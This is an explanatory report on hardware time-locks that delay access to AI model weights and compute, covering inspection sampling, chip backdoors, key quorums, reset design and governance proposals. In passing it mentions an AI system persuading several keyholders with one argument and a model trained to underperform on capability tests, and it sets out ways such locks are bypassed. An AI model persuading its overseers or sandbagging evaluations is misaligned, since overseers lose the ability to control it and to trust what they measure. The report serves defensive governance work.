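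A seal wouldn't stop attacks that use only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such an attack on AMD's servers that worked every time (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has listed firmware updates for it, so a gate should refuse machines without them.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can't open 100,000 accelerators, but a random sample shows whether tampering is widespread. If 1% of the chips are altered, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are unaltered is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 299 chips, that is 4.95%. An inspector who examines 299 randomly chosen chips and finds no tampering can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are altered. The required sample size is almost the same for a fleet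 of 100,000 chips as for a million.

This assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If an inspection catches only half of them, a fleet with 1% altered chips looks like one with 0.5%, and the sample has to double.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Clean inspections needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

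The recognition rate could be very low for ordinary servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their interposer takes minutes to install. An owner could presumably remove it just as quickly, and without a seal there might be nothing for an inspector to find. But Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people can apparently defeat, and they suggest combining seals with the cameras that data centres already have.

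The choice also has to be random. The inspector needs a complete register of chips, preferably from the factory, and should announce the selection only on arrival. An owner could also try to pass by reporting altered chips as missing. If 1% of the fleet's chips are altered, a sample of 299 contains about three of them on average, so the owner would need to hide only about three chips. If the inspector excuses just one missing chip, the confidence falls from 95% to 80%, and restoring it takes a sample of 473. It is simpler to count every missing chip as altered.

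Even if an inspector finds no altered chips in the sample, just under 1% of the 100,000 chips, or almost 1,000, could still be altered. To be 95% confident of finding at least one of ten altered chips, the inspector would have to examine about 26,000. If only one chip were altered, the inspector would have to examine 95,000. Sampling can therefore support a delay on computation, where the owner needs thousands of unlocked chips, but it is almost useless for a delay on weights, where one unlocked chip is enough.

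### Backdoors from the design office or the factory

A backdoor in the hardware could let anyone who knows about it, including the owner, open the gate early without breaking the lock. It could also let a rival shut down or quietly sabotage a country's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne worry especially about states that help design hardware that will later restrict them. Such a state might propose an enclosure with a weakness to one particular kind of laser, which reviewers could easily mistake for an accidental flaw.

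Large chips offer more places to hide a backdoor. O'Gara and colleagues point out that small features and many layers of wiring make it harder for an attacker to find the security circuits, but also for a defender to find a malicious addition. This is a good reason to put the gate in a small, separate processor with a published design. Independent experts can study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen finished chips.

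The sampling calculation also applies to these scans, but only for detecting alterations made to some of the chips in the factory. If the backdoor is in the published design, every chip will match the design, so scans won't reveal it however many chips are checked. Someone has to find it by studying the design.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on a majority vote. Suppose each processor has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do, which is enough to control the vote, is about one in 3,400. If the gate opened only when all three agreed, the chance of having enough backdoored processors to force it open would fall to one in a million, but there would be about a 3% chance of having at least one that could hold it shut. These figures assume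 independence, so using three manufacturers would not help if they all used the same flawed design.

If the processor is separate, someone may divert accelerators before the factory fits it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each accelerator with one particular processor, so that the accelerator can't run without it. Putting both on the same piece of silicon would also work, but it needs the accelerator maker's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development.

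### What a reviewer should ask to see

1. A drawing of the protected boundary that marks the clock, gate, key and reset path, and every wire, pipe and connector that crosses the wall.
2. A written description of the attacker the maker had in mind, with a budget, the time alone with the machine and the number of chips. It should state whether physical attacks by the owner are in scope, since for Intel's and AMD's server protections they are not.
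3. An account of where a usable key exists on each day of the wait. If the answer is ever "in the memory of an ordinary server", the owner may be able to read it.
4. A report from an outside team that attacked the finished product, both running at full heat and unplugged. It should give the cost and time for the first chip and for the tenth, and the number of chips destroyed on the way.
5. Records of false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below one in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 10,000 enclosures running for three years.
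6. A blind trial of the inspectors, using chips that someone has secretly altered. If they find all of 59, the reviewer can be 95% confident that they recognise more than 95% of alterations of that kind. A new kind of alteration needs a new trial.
7. The guarantee processor's complete design, and scans of finished chips that the reviewer picked at random.

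## Designing the authorised reset

A delay that nobody can adjust will eventually cause problems for honest users. Clocks stop, machines break, researchers find flaws in the gate's firmware, and keyholders lose their keys. In an emergency, the wait itself may do harm. But an attacker can exploit any permitted way of changing the wait, and tricking someone into signing a reset may be easier than drilling through a sealed enclosure.

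Faults are routine in a large fleet. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of locking by mistake. The chance that none of them does is 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>, or 90.5%, so a job that needs every chip has a 9.5% chance of interruption each day, or about one stoppage every ten days. If the authorisers take a day to unlock a chip, the job is idle for one day in eleven. Keeping a few spare chips is a better remedy than a faster reset, because the operators can swap one in and restart from the last save without waiting for the authorisers.

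### Cancel, extend, restart and shorten

A single "reset" permission often combines four powers. A designer should separate them, as their effects on day 20 of a 30-day wait show.

| Power | Effect on day 20 | Harm if someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Ends the request, so the developer must file again | The developer loses 20 days |
| Extend | Moves the opening from day 30 to, say, day 40 | The developer loses 10 days |
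| Restart | Sets the count back to zero | The developer loses 20 days |
| Shorten | Opens the gate early | The weights may leak, and nobody can recall the copies |

Cancelling a request, or extending or restarting its delay, can only prevent or postpone access. Someone who did this repeatedly could block a model indefinitely, which is a serious abuse, but the developer would notice and could appeal. Wrongly shortening a delay may be impossible to undo within minutes. Shortening therefore needs more signatures and more notice, and preferably separate keys, so that someone who must be able to cancel quickly can't also grant early access.

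The rules should also require a restarted wait to keep its original length, or someone could shorten a 30-day wait by restarting it as a one-day wait. For an expiring permission, the danger is instead that extending or restarting it prolongs access.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a lock in Amazon's cloud storage that stops customers from deleting or overwriting files before a set date. In compliance mode, anyone with permission to set the date can move it later, but nobody can move it earlier, not even the customer's most powerful account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. Amazon runs the machines, so the product doesn't show whether such a rule would hold against the hardware's owner.

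### Choosing a quorum

Suppose five organisations each hold one key. Over a year, each has a 2% chance of losing its key and a 5% chance of signing something it shouldn't because of bribery, threats or deception. A *lockout* happens when too few keys remain to form a quorum. *Misuse* becomes possible when a quorum of keyholders has been corrupted or fooled.

With a quorum of three, a lockout requires at least three lost keys. There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five, so the chance of exactly three losses is 10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0077%. The chance of four or five losses adds very little to the total.

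| Signatures needed | Chance of lockout | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 9.6% | 0.00003% |

Three of five is the best choice if lockout and misuse are equally bad, but they rarely are. If the keyholders can't form a quorum to shorten a 30-day wait, the developer just waits out the remaining days, so the designer can require four signatures for that, which makes misuse nearly 40 times less likely. Requiring three is safer for restoring a lost decryption key, because the weights may be gone for good if the keyholders can't form a quorum.

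If one signature is enough to cancel a request, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five keyholders will use theirs wrongly during the year. A reasonable compromise is to let any one keyholder hold the gate shut for a week, but require three to cancel the request outright.

Requiring every keyholder to take part has caused a lockout. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed keys from all three trustees to count the votes in its election, but one trustee lost a key and nobody could read the result (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to hold the vote again and require any two of the three keys. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key, that change cuts the risk of lockout from 5.9% to 0.12%. But two trustees can now collude to read individual votes, which the original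 arrangement was meant to prevent.

### When keyholders fail together

The quorum figures assume that keyholders fail independently. But keyholders may use the same signing device, answer to the same government or believe the same false message, and an AI system might persuade several of them with one argument.

Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of a single event that compromises all five. Requiring a fourth signature then reduces the chance of misuse only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while still raising the chance of lockout from 0.008% to 0.38%. Without such an event, if two of the five always give in together, the chance of misuse with three signatures rises from 0.12% to 0.7%.

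In April 2026 an attacker took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing any keyholder's key. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), published two days later, reconstructs the theft from public transaction records and Drift's timeline. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could together take administrative actions with immediate effect. The attacker got two members to sign harmful transactions, probably by misleading them about what they were approving.

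Approvals on that network normally expire within minutes, but the attacker saved the approvals for later by using a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which cancelled the saved approvals. By 30 March the attacker had two valid approvals again, and on 1 April used them to take over the exchange's controls, then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Drift called it a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

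A designer who assumed a 5% annual risk per keyholder would have expected a two-of-five quorum to fail about once in 44 years. Drift's attacker obtained two approvals twice within about a week. Any figure for human error is a guess, so the calculation is more useful for comparing quorums than for predicting how often one will fail.

Each approval to reset a hardware lock should include a nonce from the gate and an expiry date, so nobody can save it for later. The keyholder's signing device should display the model's hash, the machine and the new opening date in plain words, and it should not depend on the computer that sent the request. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) also recommends using signing devices and software from different makers, so that one flaw can't compromise them all.

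### Lost and stolen keys

A second copy of each key protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Suppose each of the five organisations gives a copy to a second person, who is just as likely to lose or misuse it. The chance that an organisation loses both copies falls to 0.04%, so a lockout becomes extremely unlikely. But the chance that at least one of its two keyholders misuses the key nearly doubles, to 9.75%, and the chance that enough keys are misused to provide the three required signatures rises from 0.12% to 0.8%. Petrie recommends certified security modules and strong physical controls wherever authorisers keep their keys, and the same protections should apply to backups.

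Checking the keys regularly reduces lockouts without creating more copies. If each keyholder signs a test message every month and the group promptly replaces any missing key, a lockout happens only if three keys are lost in the same month. The yearly risk of a lockout falls from 0.008% to about 0.00006%. The test message has to be one that the gate won't accept as an approval.

Replacing a key changes who can open the lock, so replacement needs at least as much protection as shortening the wait. Otherwise an attacker could report three keys lost, supply three new ones and form a quorum. Suspending a stolen key can be much quicker, because it only removes a signature. But a third suspension would leave only two usable keys and cause a lockout, so two suspensions should trigger a review before anyone can suspend a third key.

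*OP_VAULT* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023) suggests another protection against lockout, an easier recovery method that becomes available after a delay in case the main key proves "too highly secure". The 30-day lock could require four signatures to restore a lost decryption key, but accept three after a public notice has been posted for 60 days. A security module has to enforce the 60-day wait, because if the keyholders simply held shares of the decryption key, any three of which could rebuild it, they could do so on the first day.

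### Request, public wait, veto, release

A waiting period gives people time to notice a wrongful request and stop it. Cryptocurrency developers have worked out this approach in most detail, because a stolen coin, like a leaked model, is very hard to get back.

Normally, anyone who has a Bitcoin owner's private key can spend the coins at once. A *vault* adds a delay between the public announcement of a withdrawal and its completion. Until the delay ends, the owner can divert the coins to a recovery wallet whose keys are kept in more secure places. In Swambo and colleagues' design, the delay starts only when someone asks to withdraw, as in the 30-day specification. A group of computers they call a *watchtower* looks for withdrawals that the owner didn't make.

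The recovery key is itself worth stealing. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) describes a vault in which that key can only lock the coins up again. A thief with both of the vault's keys can't take the coins as long as the owner keeps relocking them, though the thief could presumably block the owner in the same way. A hardware lock can follow the same rule. A veto should leave the decryption key where it is and never send it somewhere supposedly safer.

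Vaults are mostly designs and prototypes. Swambo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the industry hadn't deployed them. O'Beirne and Sanders proposed adding them to Bitcoin's rules, but stopped advocating that version in May 2025 in favour of a more general one, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT*.

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can already use the pattern. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* is a ready-made component with separate roles for proposing an action, cancelling it and carrying it out. Proposing a cancelled action again restarts the delay. Any change to the minimum delay must also be proposed and is subject to the existing delay, so an attacker cannot cut it to zero and then act immediately.

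Apple uses a shorter delay on iPhones. Its *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that, away from familiar places such as home, changing the Apple Account password requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and a second check. The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. Turning the protection off away from those places also takes an hour. By default, the delay doesn't apply at familiar places, and arriving at one may end it early, so a thief who lives or works with the owner may avoid it. Users can choose to apply the delay everywhere. University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that the wait also delays legitimate troubleshooting.

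In the 30-day lock, a request to open early on day 3 might go as follows.

1. The developer asks for early release, naming the model's hash, the machine and the reason.
2. Four of the five keyholders sign. Each approval includes the gate's nonce and lapses after a week.
3. The time servers publish the request and sign a dated statement that they have done so.
4. For 72 hours, either of two watchers outside the group of keyholders can veto it.
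5. On day 6 the gate asks the servers for a fresh signed statement that nobody has objected. It then checks the machine's attestation and releases the key.

Step 5 stops the owner from evading a veto by cutting the network cable. If the gate counted a missing response as consent, the owner could block every veto before it arrived.

Vetoes are most useful when a single event could compromise every keyholder, because extra signatures don't reduce that risk. If the chance of such an event is 1%, a quorum can't bring the risk of misuse below 1%. Adding an independent watcher who can veto requests and has a 90% chance of catching a wrongful one lowers the risk to about 0.1%, and a second such watcher lowers it to 0.01%. If a watcher vetoes a legitimate request, the developer only has to finish the ordinary wait.

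Some emergencies can't wait 72 hours. A faster route should give narrower access, such as letting one sealed machine run the model for 24 hours before the key is erased. This route might require all five keyholders to agree. If nobody replaces lost keys, there is a 9.6% chance of being locked out of it over a year, but the 72-hour route would still be available.

### Hidden resets

An attacker will look for ways to end the wait other than the listed resets. Most of these exist for good reasons, such as repair or testing.

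| Hidden reset | How it can end the wait | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs firmware | New firmware leaves out the delay | The gate also requires the authorisers' signatures |
| Old signed firmware | An attacker uses a flaw that later versions fixed | A ratchet that rejects old versions |
| Factory debug mode | An engineer reads the key or rewrites the start date | The factory disables it permanently, or entering it erases the key |
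| Right to set the clock | The owner moves the clock forward 30 days | The clock has no setting command |
| Replacement part | A new module has no record of a pending wait | The gate treats a blank record as locked |
| Backup of the decryption key | Someone decrypts the weights elsewhere | Keyholders can restore it only into another lock |

A quorum gives little protection if whoever holds the firmware signing key can bypass it. Under Petrie's licensing design, two-thirds of an approved group of regulators might have to sign each licence. But the manufacturer alone signs the firmware that holds the regulators' public keys, so anyone who controls its signing key can replace the regulators with anyone else. Petrie warns that someone could steal this key or get an employee to add a backdoor. If there is a 5% chance each year that either happens, the total risk of misuse is just over 5%, even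 if the risk from the regulators' quorum is only 0.12%.

Replacement parts need their own rule. If a server fails on day 25 of the delay and the developer moves the encrypted weights to another, the second server must start again at day 0, because the request named the first. Crediting the second server with 25 days would be fair to an honest developer, but it would shorten that server's wait, so it should need the same approval as any other shortening.

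Administrators' tools can also hide a reset. To override Amazon's governance mode, a user needs the special permission and must explicitly request the override. But Amazon's web console makes that request automatically, so a user with the permission who tries to delete a locked file will succeed. In the stricter compliance mode, the only way to delete a file early is to close the whole account. Similarly, OpenZeppelin's component can start with an administrator who assigns all the other roles, and the documentation advises giving up that position as soon as setup is complete.

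A reviewer could find many of these routes by giving a test team each legitimate credential in turn, including the repair technician's and the manufacturer's, and asking the team to open the lock a day early.

### How FlexHEG would update its rules

The most careful work on who may change a lock after delivery is on FlexHEG, the sealed accelerator design described earlier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a scheme for chips governed by a treaty.

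1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of several *approvers* in the guarantee processor. They would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. The processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
3. Each set of rules has a limited life, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a successor by then, the chip locks.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current ones.

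Using different thresholds for changing and extending the rules avoids most of the usual trade-off between the risk of attack and the risk of lockout. With five approvers and the same assumed risks, the chance that an attacker can change the rules is 0.00003%, and the chance that lost keys prevent an extension is 0.008%. The 9.6% risk of lockout applies only to new rules, but it still matters because one lost key would prevent any rule change until the approvers had some other way to replace it.

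The option to extend the existing rules is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, an approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign anything and wait for everyone else's chips to stop working. But if one approver could extend the rules alone, it could publicly agree to stricter ones while secretly keeping some of its data centres on the old ones. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could combine to threaten the third.

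Attestation would reveal which rules a chip is running, but the owner could avoid this by claiming to have lost the chip. The paper therefore also suggests keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, though the paper leaves the details to future research.

Giving everyone a veto also has a political drawback, because the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. The alternative is to accept *k* votes out of *n*, but a major state would probably insist on having enough votes to block changes alone, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 (the paper gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few). For example, if seven of ten votes can pass a rule, a state needs four to block it.

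A rule change that cuts the wait from 30 days to one would shorten every pending wait at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for a small change to a setting within a fixed range, and more for replacing the whole firmware. They also point out that an update could change who approves later updates. An attacker could then install friendly approvers before shortening the wait. OpenZeppelin's rule would help here. Any change to the delay or the approvers should take effect only after the existing delay has passed, and requests already under way should keep the rules they started with.

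Security patches can't wait 30 days. But a signature doesn't show whether new firmware repairs a flaw or removes the delay, so a fast route for patches would let through both kinds. Instead, the authorisers could freeze all releases as soon as someone reports a flaw, then review the patch at an ordinary pace. A freeze delays the developer but can't cause an early release.

David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG included permanent limits on future rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of that idea are probably not feasible in early versions. One difficulty is defining a limit such as "no rule may put a particular state at a disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check. A minimum wait is much easier to define, because "never less than 30 days" is a comparison between two numbers. The manufacturer would still have to put the comparison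 in circuitry or code that no update can replace, and nobody could repair a flaw in that part.

### Whether to allow early release at all

A lock that nobody can open early protects the keyholders as well as the weights. O'Beirne and Sanders discuss the "$5 wrench attack", in which a criminal threatens a coin owner instead of breaking the cryptography. Their vault could let the owner prove that the coins are out of reach for now, so the criminal has little to gain from a threat. Bank time locks worked for the same reason. Bribing keyholders or secretly ordering them to open the lock early would also fail, because they can't shorten the wait.

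Apple deliberately gave up the power to change a limit on the security modules that guard backups of customers' passwords. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the modules allow ten attempts at the security code and destroy the backup after the tenth failure. The access cards needed to change this limit no longer exist, and the modules delete their private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware. Customers who lose a backup this way can enrol again, presumably because most still have their passwords on a device, but a developer that lost the only key to its weights would have to train the model again.

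The case for early release depends on emergencies, in which a new model might be the best tool for repairing a software flaw that attackers are already using or for responding to an epidemic. A fixed wait also provides no way to correct mistakes, such as a wrong hash in a request filed on day 1 that nobody notices until day 29. And a government that expects to need an exception may refuse a lock without one.

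If early release requires four of five signatures and there is a 1% chance of a failure common to the signers, the yearly risk of misuse is roughly 1%. If a wrongful opening would do as much harm as an unmet emergency, early release is worthwhile only if a real emergency has more than about a 1% chance of occurring each year. The emergency must also be one that older models can't handle and that will be over, or much worse, within 30 days. Adding watchers with a veto could lower the threshold to 0.1% or less, but it slows the response by three days.

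For a 30-day wait on weights, it is probably better to leave out early release. The keyholders could still cancel a request, or restore a lost key into another lock where the wait starts again. An emergency is more likely during a year-long wait, which makes the slow procedure with four signatures and a veto easier to justify. A delay on computation has less need for an exception if some work can always continue. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests always allowing small clusters of chips to run anything, and larger clusters to run models the authorities have already approved, though it expects the small-cluster fallback to be too hard to build into early versions.

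Even if the lock has no official route for early release, a government in a crisis would still want it opened and would turn to whoever can sign new firmware. A designer who wants no early release therefore has to make sure that the manufacturer can't provide it either.

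## Binding a developer that owns the hardware

A time delay binds a developer that owns its machines only if the developer cannot bypass the lock or make someone else open it. Rivals and governments need to be able to check this themselves before they can rely on the delay.

### Five conditions

The argument that a lock binds its owner needs five things to be true.

1. The developer has no usable copy of the weights outside the lock.
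2. It can't get enough unlocked computing power, owned or rented, to do the forbidden work or train an equivalent model during the wait.
3. It can't approve a reset or sign new firmware for the gate on its own.
4. Breaking the lock physically would cost more, or take longer, than waiting.
5. Outsiders can check the other four.

If the first four hold, the developer is forced to wait. Others can verify this only if the fifth also holds.

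A delay on access to the weights fails if the developer has a copy of them, but a delay that keeps chips idle can still work as long as the developer has nowhere else to run that copy.

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a rival is 90% confident of each of the first four conditions, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 66% confident that all four hold. If it is certain of three but only 50% confident about unlocked chips, its confidence in all four together is 50%, and a stronger enclosure would not raise it.

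| Condition | Company that rents its chips | Company that designs its own chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy outside the lock | Doubtful, because its staff handle the weights during training | Doubtful, for the same reason | Doubtful; it could also demand a copy from a company |
| Too little unlocked computing power | Holds only if every large provider applies the delay | Fails unless somebody counts the chips at the factory | Fails if it has its own factories or a hidden stock |
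| No sole control of resets or firmware | Usually holds | Fails unless outsiders hold some of the keys | Fails if it can order enough keyholders to sign |
| No cheap physical bypass | Holds while the provider keeps it away from the machines | Doubtful, because it knows the design | Doubtful, because it can afford many laboratories |
| Outsiders can check | Possible through the provider | Needs access to the design and the factory | Needs inspectors, whom the state can expel |

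A developer that rents its hardware is the easiest to bind. The cloud provider controls the building, so the developer can't attach a circuit board to a server's memory or heat a clock crystal. The chip's maker signs the firmware. A provider could impose a 30-day wait on new capacity this year by leaving it switched off for that long.

The developer could go to a second provider, though, so the rule has to cover all the large ones. Providers already have to turn some customers away. Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote on 4 December 2026 that a new Commerce Department rule takes a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. A waiting period could use the same customer identity checks, but the provider would also need to know which model the customer was training. A provider that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient,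 so someone else should hold the authoriser's key.

Some companies, such as Google and Amazon, design accelerators for their own data centres. Such a company normally controls the key that signs the firmware and knows every test mode, so it can remove the delay at any time. Preventing this would require building the authorisers' public keys into the gate's permanent circuitry, so that new firmware needs their signatures as well as the company's. Someone outside the company should also design the gate.

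The company could still order a batch of chips without the gate. Few factories can make advanced chips, so counting them is practical, but the count has to be accurate. If a company orders a million chips and the inspectors' count is off by 1%, 10,000 chips could be missing from the register.

**States.** A government can order a manufacturer in its own country to sign new firmware, and can probably coerce any keyholder who lives there. Spreading the quorum over several countries helps against both, but not against physical attacks, for which a state has far more resources than a company. In the earlier example, unlocking 10,000 chips took about 20,000 attempts, or five and a half years for ten laboratories. A state that no longer cared about secrecy could equip 1,000 laboratories and, once it had worked out the method, finish in 20 days.

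Against a state, the lock mainly gives other states time to react. It is useful if breaking enough chips takes longer than noticing the attempt and responding. If breaking them takes 20 days, weekly inspections and a week-long response would leave six days to spare, but with monthly inspections the state could finish before anyone noticed.

### Self-restraint and commitments that others can rely on

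A developer shows self-restraint when it could act but chooses not to. Others can rely on its commitment when it gives up the ability to act, or when it would soon be caught breaking its word and would lose more than it gained.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Anthropic, a leading developer, has imposed a minimum delay on itself, but announced no hardware to enforce it.

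The TechTrenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the announcement doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or to log which jobs use the new model. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the pledge a first step and asks for a law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself.

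A hardware lock couldn't enforce Anthropic's rule in its current form. Withholding the decryption key for 14 days would also stop the safety work that the rule exempts. Releasing it for safety work would let staff use the model for anything, because the lock can't distinguish safety experiments from other work. One compromise would be to release the key on the first day only to a small, sealed group of machines with a fixed usage allowance, where an outside evaluator approved each program. Other machines would receive the key on day 14. The evaluator would still have to judge what counts as safety work, but a mistake would affect only a few machines.

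Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei expects them to check whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the idea but says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A lock could ease that conflict, because an evaluator could confirm that a model stayed locked for 14 days with the gate's signed records and some assurance about copies of the model, without access to the company's research.

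A company can also rewrite a promise it made to itself. In 2023 Anthropic said that before reaching one level of risk, it would define the safety standard for the next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus, which it treated as having reached one such level, without defining the next as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to make that revision.

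Competition gives companies a reason to make such changes. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Suppose that waiting leaves a company 1 unit better off than carrying on if its rival also waits, and 3 units worse off if the rival carries on. The company should wait only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will wait.

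If the rival would carry on unless a lock stopped it, the 66% confidence calculated above is too low for the company to justify waiting. Raising confidence in each condition from 90% to 95% would bring overall confidence to 81%, which is high enough. Being able to check a rival's lock can therefore matter as much as the lock's strength.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards to pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure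 of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick, alongside other evaluations.

The proposal does not cover hardware locks, spare copies, unlocked chips or who would hold the keys. It also gives no figure for any threshold, no date and no body to enforce the limits. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a cost to its business. It says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, a problem that checking would solve.

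OpenAI's limits concern what a model can do, which a clock can't measure, but a lock could still help enforce them. An enclave could test a new model's perplexity on a secret set of texts and sign the result. The gate could then withhold the key from any model past the threshold until the authorisers had reviewed its safeguards. The developer might train the model to do badly on such tests, so the authorisers would also need other evidence, and a fixed minimum wait would give them time to collect it.

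### Proposals that would bind states

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the plan's rules for AI chips. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Any data centre that trained models would have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove what code it was running. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either country halt them at any time. If that technology weren't ready, the two countries would use cruder off-switches.

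One way to build this is to make each chip require a current licence from both governments. Either could then impose a 30-day wait by refusing to sign until day 30, and neither could end the wait alone. However, either could also stop the other's AI industry. If each has a 5% chance per year of doing so wrongly, by mistake or to gain an advantage in another dispute, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10% per year. The threat of retaliation would discourage deliberate abuse, but actual retaliation could leave both countries' AI industries stopped.

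Plan A depends much more on controlling chips than on locking up weights. It would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that any company with as much computing power could train something comparable. A 30-day lock on one company's weights would achieve little if its competitors could train a similar model in the meantime, so limits on their chips are essential. The plan would also stop large companies from training new *open-weight* models after 2030. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so a lock cannot delay access to them.

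*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would go further. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify their use. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

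MIRI's cap limits the amount of work, whereas a delay only postpones it. Both weaken as training methods improve, which the draft acknowledges. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model every year, a run at the cap after three years would produce a model that would originally have needed eight times that much computation. This is one reason to restrict research as well as chips. A chip can count operations, but it can't detect somebody working out a better algorithm on paper, so the draft relies on legal bans and several kinds of verification to restrict research.

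Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown, made in September 2026, and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it gives neither country control over the other's chips. Plan A's scenario assumes that the idea will stay outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029.

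### What American law would require

Of the bills that would require security mechanisms on AI chips, the Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming American law. The version introduced in May 2025 allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanisms (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says that advanced AI chips would need a way to verify their location before export. A June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Department require companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, including when there was evidence of tampering.

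By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, which the Trump administration had not endorsed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final bill. Eastland's sources said the text had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

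The Act would not impose a delay. One way to comply is to send a chip a signal and time the reply, which takes milliseconds. The timing shows where the chip is to within about 50 miles. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, explains that this needs only a software update, and that a chip would keep working normally even if it were moved. A location check therefore has no gate, withholds no secret and makes nobody wait. Companies could also comply through on-site audits, which involve no lock either.

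Tracking would still help to enforce a delay, because inspectors need to know how many chips exist and where they are. But the Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not create a register of the chips that American developers use at home, which a delay on those developers would have to cover.

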